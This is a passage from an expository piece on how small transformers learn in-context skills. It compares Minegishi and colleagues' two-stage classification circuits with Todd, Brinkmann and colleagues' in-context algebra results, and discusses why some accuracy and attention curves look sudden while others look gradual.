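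The second stage works because labels alone can rule out an answer. Suppose there are only two tasks, and an item's label is 5 in one and 9 in the other. If no two items share a label within a task and 9 appears beside a different item, the answer must be 5. With K classes and four examples, the formula that Minegishi and colleagues derived for this simplified case reduces to

accuracy = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

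This gives 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32, and the trained models matched it closely. With 128 classes it gives less than 52%, barely better than guessing between the two tasks, so a circuit that reads the labels could form without visibly changing accuracy. In the main experiment, models with 128 or more classes appeared to skip the second stage.

The picture changed when Minegishi and colleagues gave the models two or more heads per layer:

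| Metric | One head per layer | Two heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Three jumps | Smooth rise |
| Loss | A drop with each jump | Smooth fall |
| Attention measures | Shift at each jump | A marked shift in one head near step 30,000 |

In the two-head model, one head kept attending to the item itself, as in the first stage. The other showed a pattern like the second stage's around step 30,000 and ended with the full solution. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the smooth accuracy curve to the heads developing different circuits in parallel.

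Accuracy, the pass/fail metric, rises smoothly here while the continuous attention measures shift sharply, which is the reverse of the pattern in the measurement-artifact argument. The main explanation is that the metrics measure different quantities, since accuracy depends on the combined output of both heads and each attention measure tracks only one. Scale may add to the contrast, because softmax can make steady growth in the raw attention scores look abrupt. Minegishi and colleagues did not plot those raw scores, so we can't tell from their results how suddenly the weights behind the shift were changing.

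### Several skills on one scale

*Beyond Induction Heads* compares accuracy with attention. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) instead compares several skills at the same checkpoints, mostly by accuracy, and plots them beside the training loss.

They trained small transformers on sequences of statements such as "kb = i". Each letter stood for an element of a group, a set whose elements combine by fixed rules, as hours do on a clock. The letters changed meaning in every sequence, so a model could learn what they stood for only from earlier statements in the same sequence.

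| Skill | Shape of its curve | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the "=" and "," symbols | Rises with the first sharp drop in loss | First |
| Recognising which letters belong to the same group | Sharp rise | Soon afterwards |
| Copying the answer from an earlier statement | Rises with a later sharp drop in loss | Before the remaining skills |
| Using the identity, an element that leaves others unchanged | Early rise to about 50%, then gradual | Mostly after copying |
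| Eliminating answers that earlier statements rule out | Gradual rise | Alongside the identity |
| Combining several statements to find an answer | Partial improvement | Last |

Todd and colleagues scored both copying and elimination by accuracy on 128 test sequences, but accuracy rose sharply for copying and gradually for elimination. Because the scale was the same, the difference is better explained by the tests measuring different quantities. The tests may also differ in how much their items vary in difficulty, since copying is much the same in every sequence, whereas elimination can depend on several earlier statements.

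Copying shows up clearly in the loss curve partly because it is useful so often. Repeating an earlier answer solves about 68% of the training problems, averaged over sequences of different lengths. The identity rule solves only about another 4% that copying can't, and elimination about 3%. Even if the model had learned either of these skills suddenly, the average loss would have changed much less.

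Combining skills in one measure can also change the apparent shape of the curve. Todd and colleagues also tested the model only on problems it could not solve by copying, and describe a sudden rise in accuracy. The identity rule and elimination can together solve about two thirds of those problems, yet Todd and colleagues describe both skills as improving gradually. They did not report transition widths for either graph, so it is unclear whether the combined curve is steeper or only looks steeper because it follows a long flat stretch.
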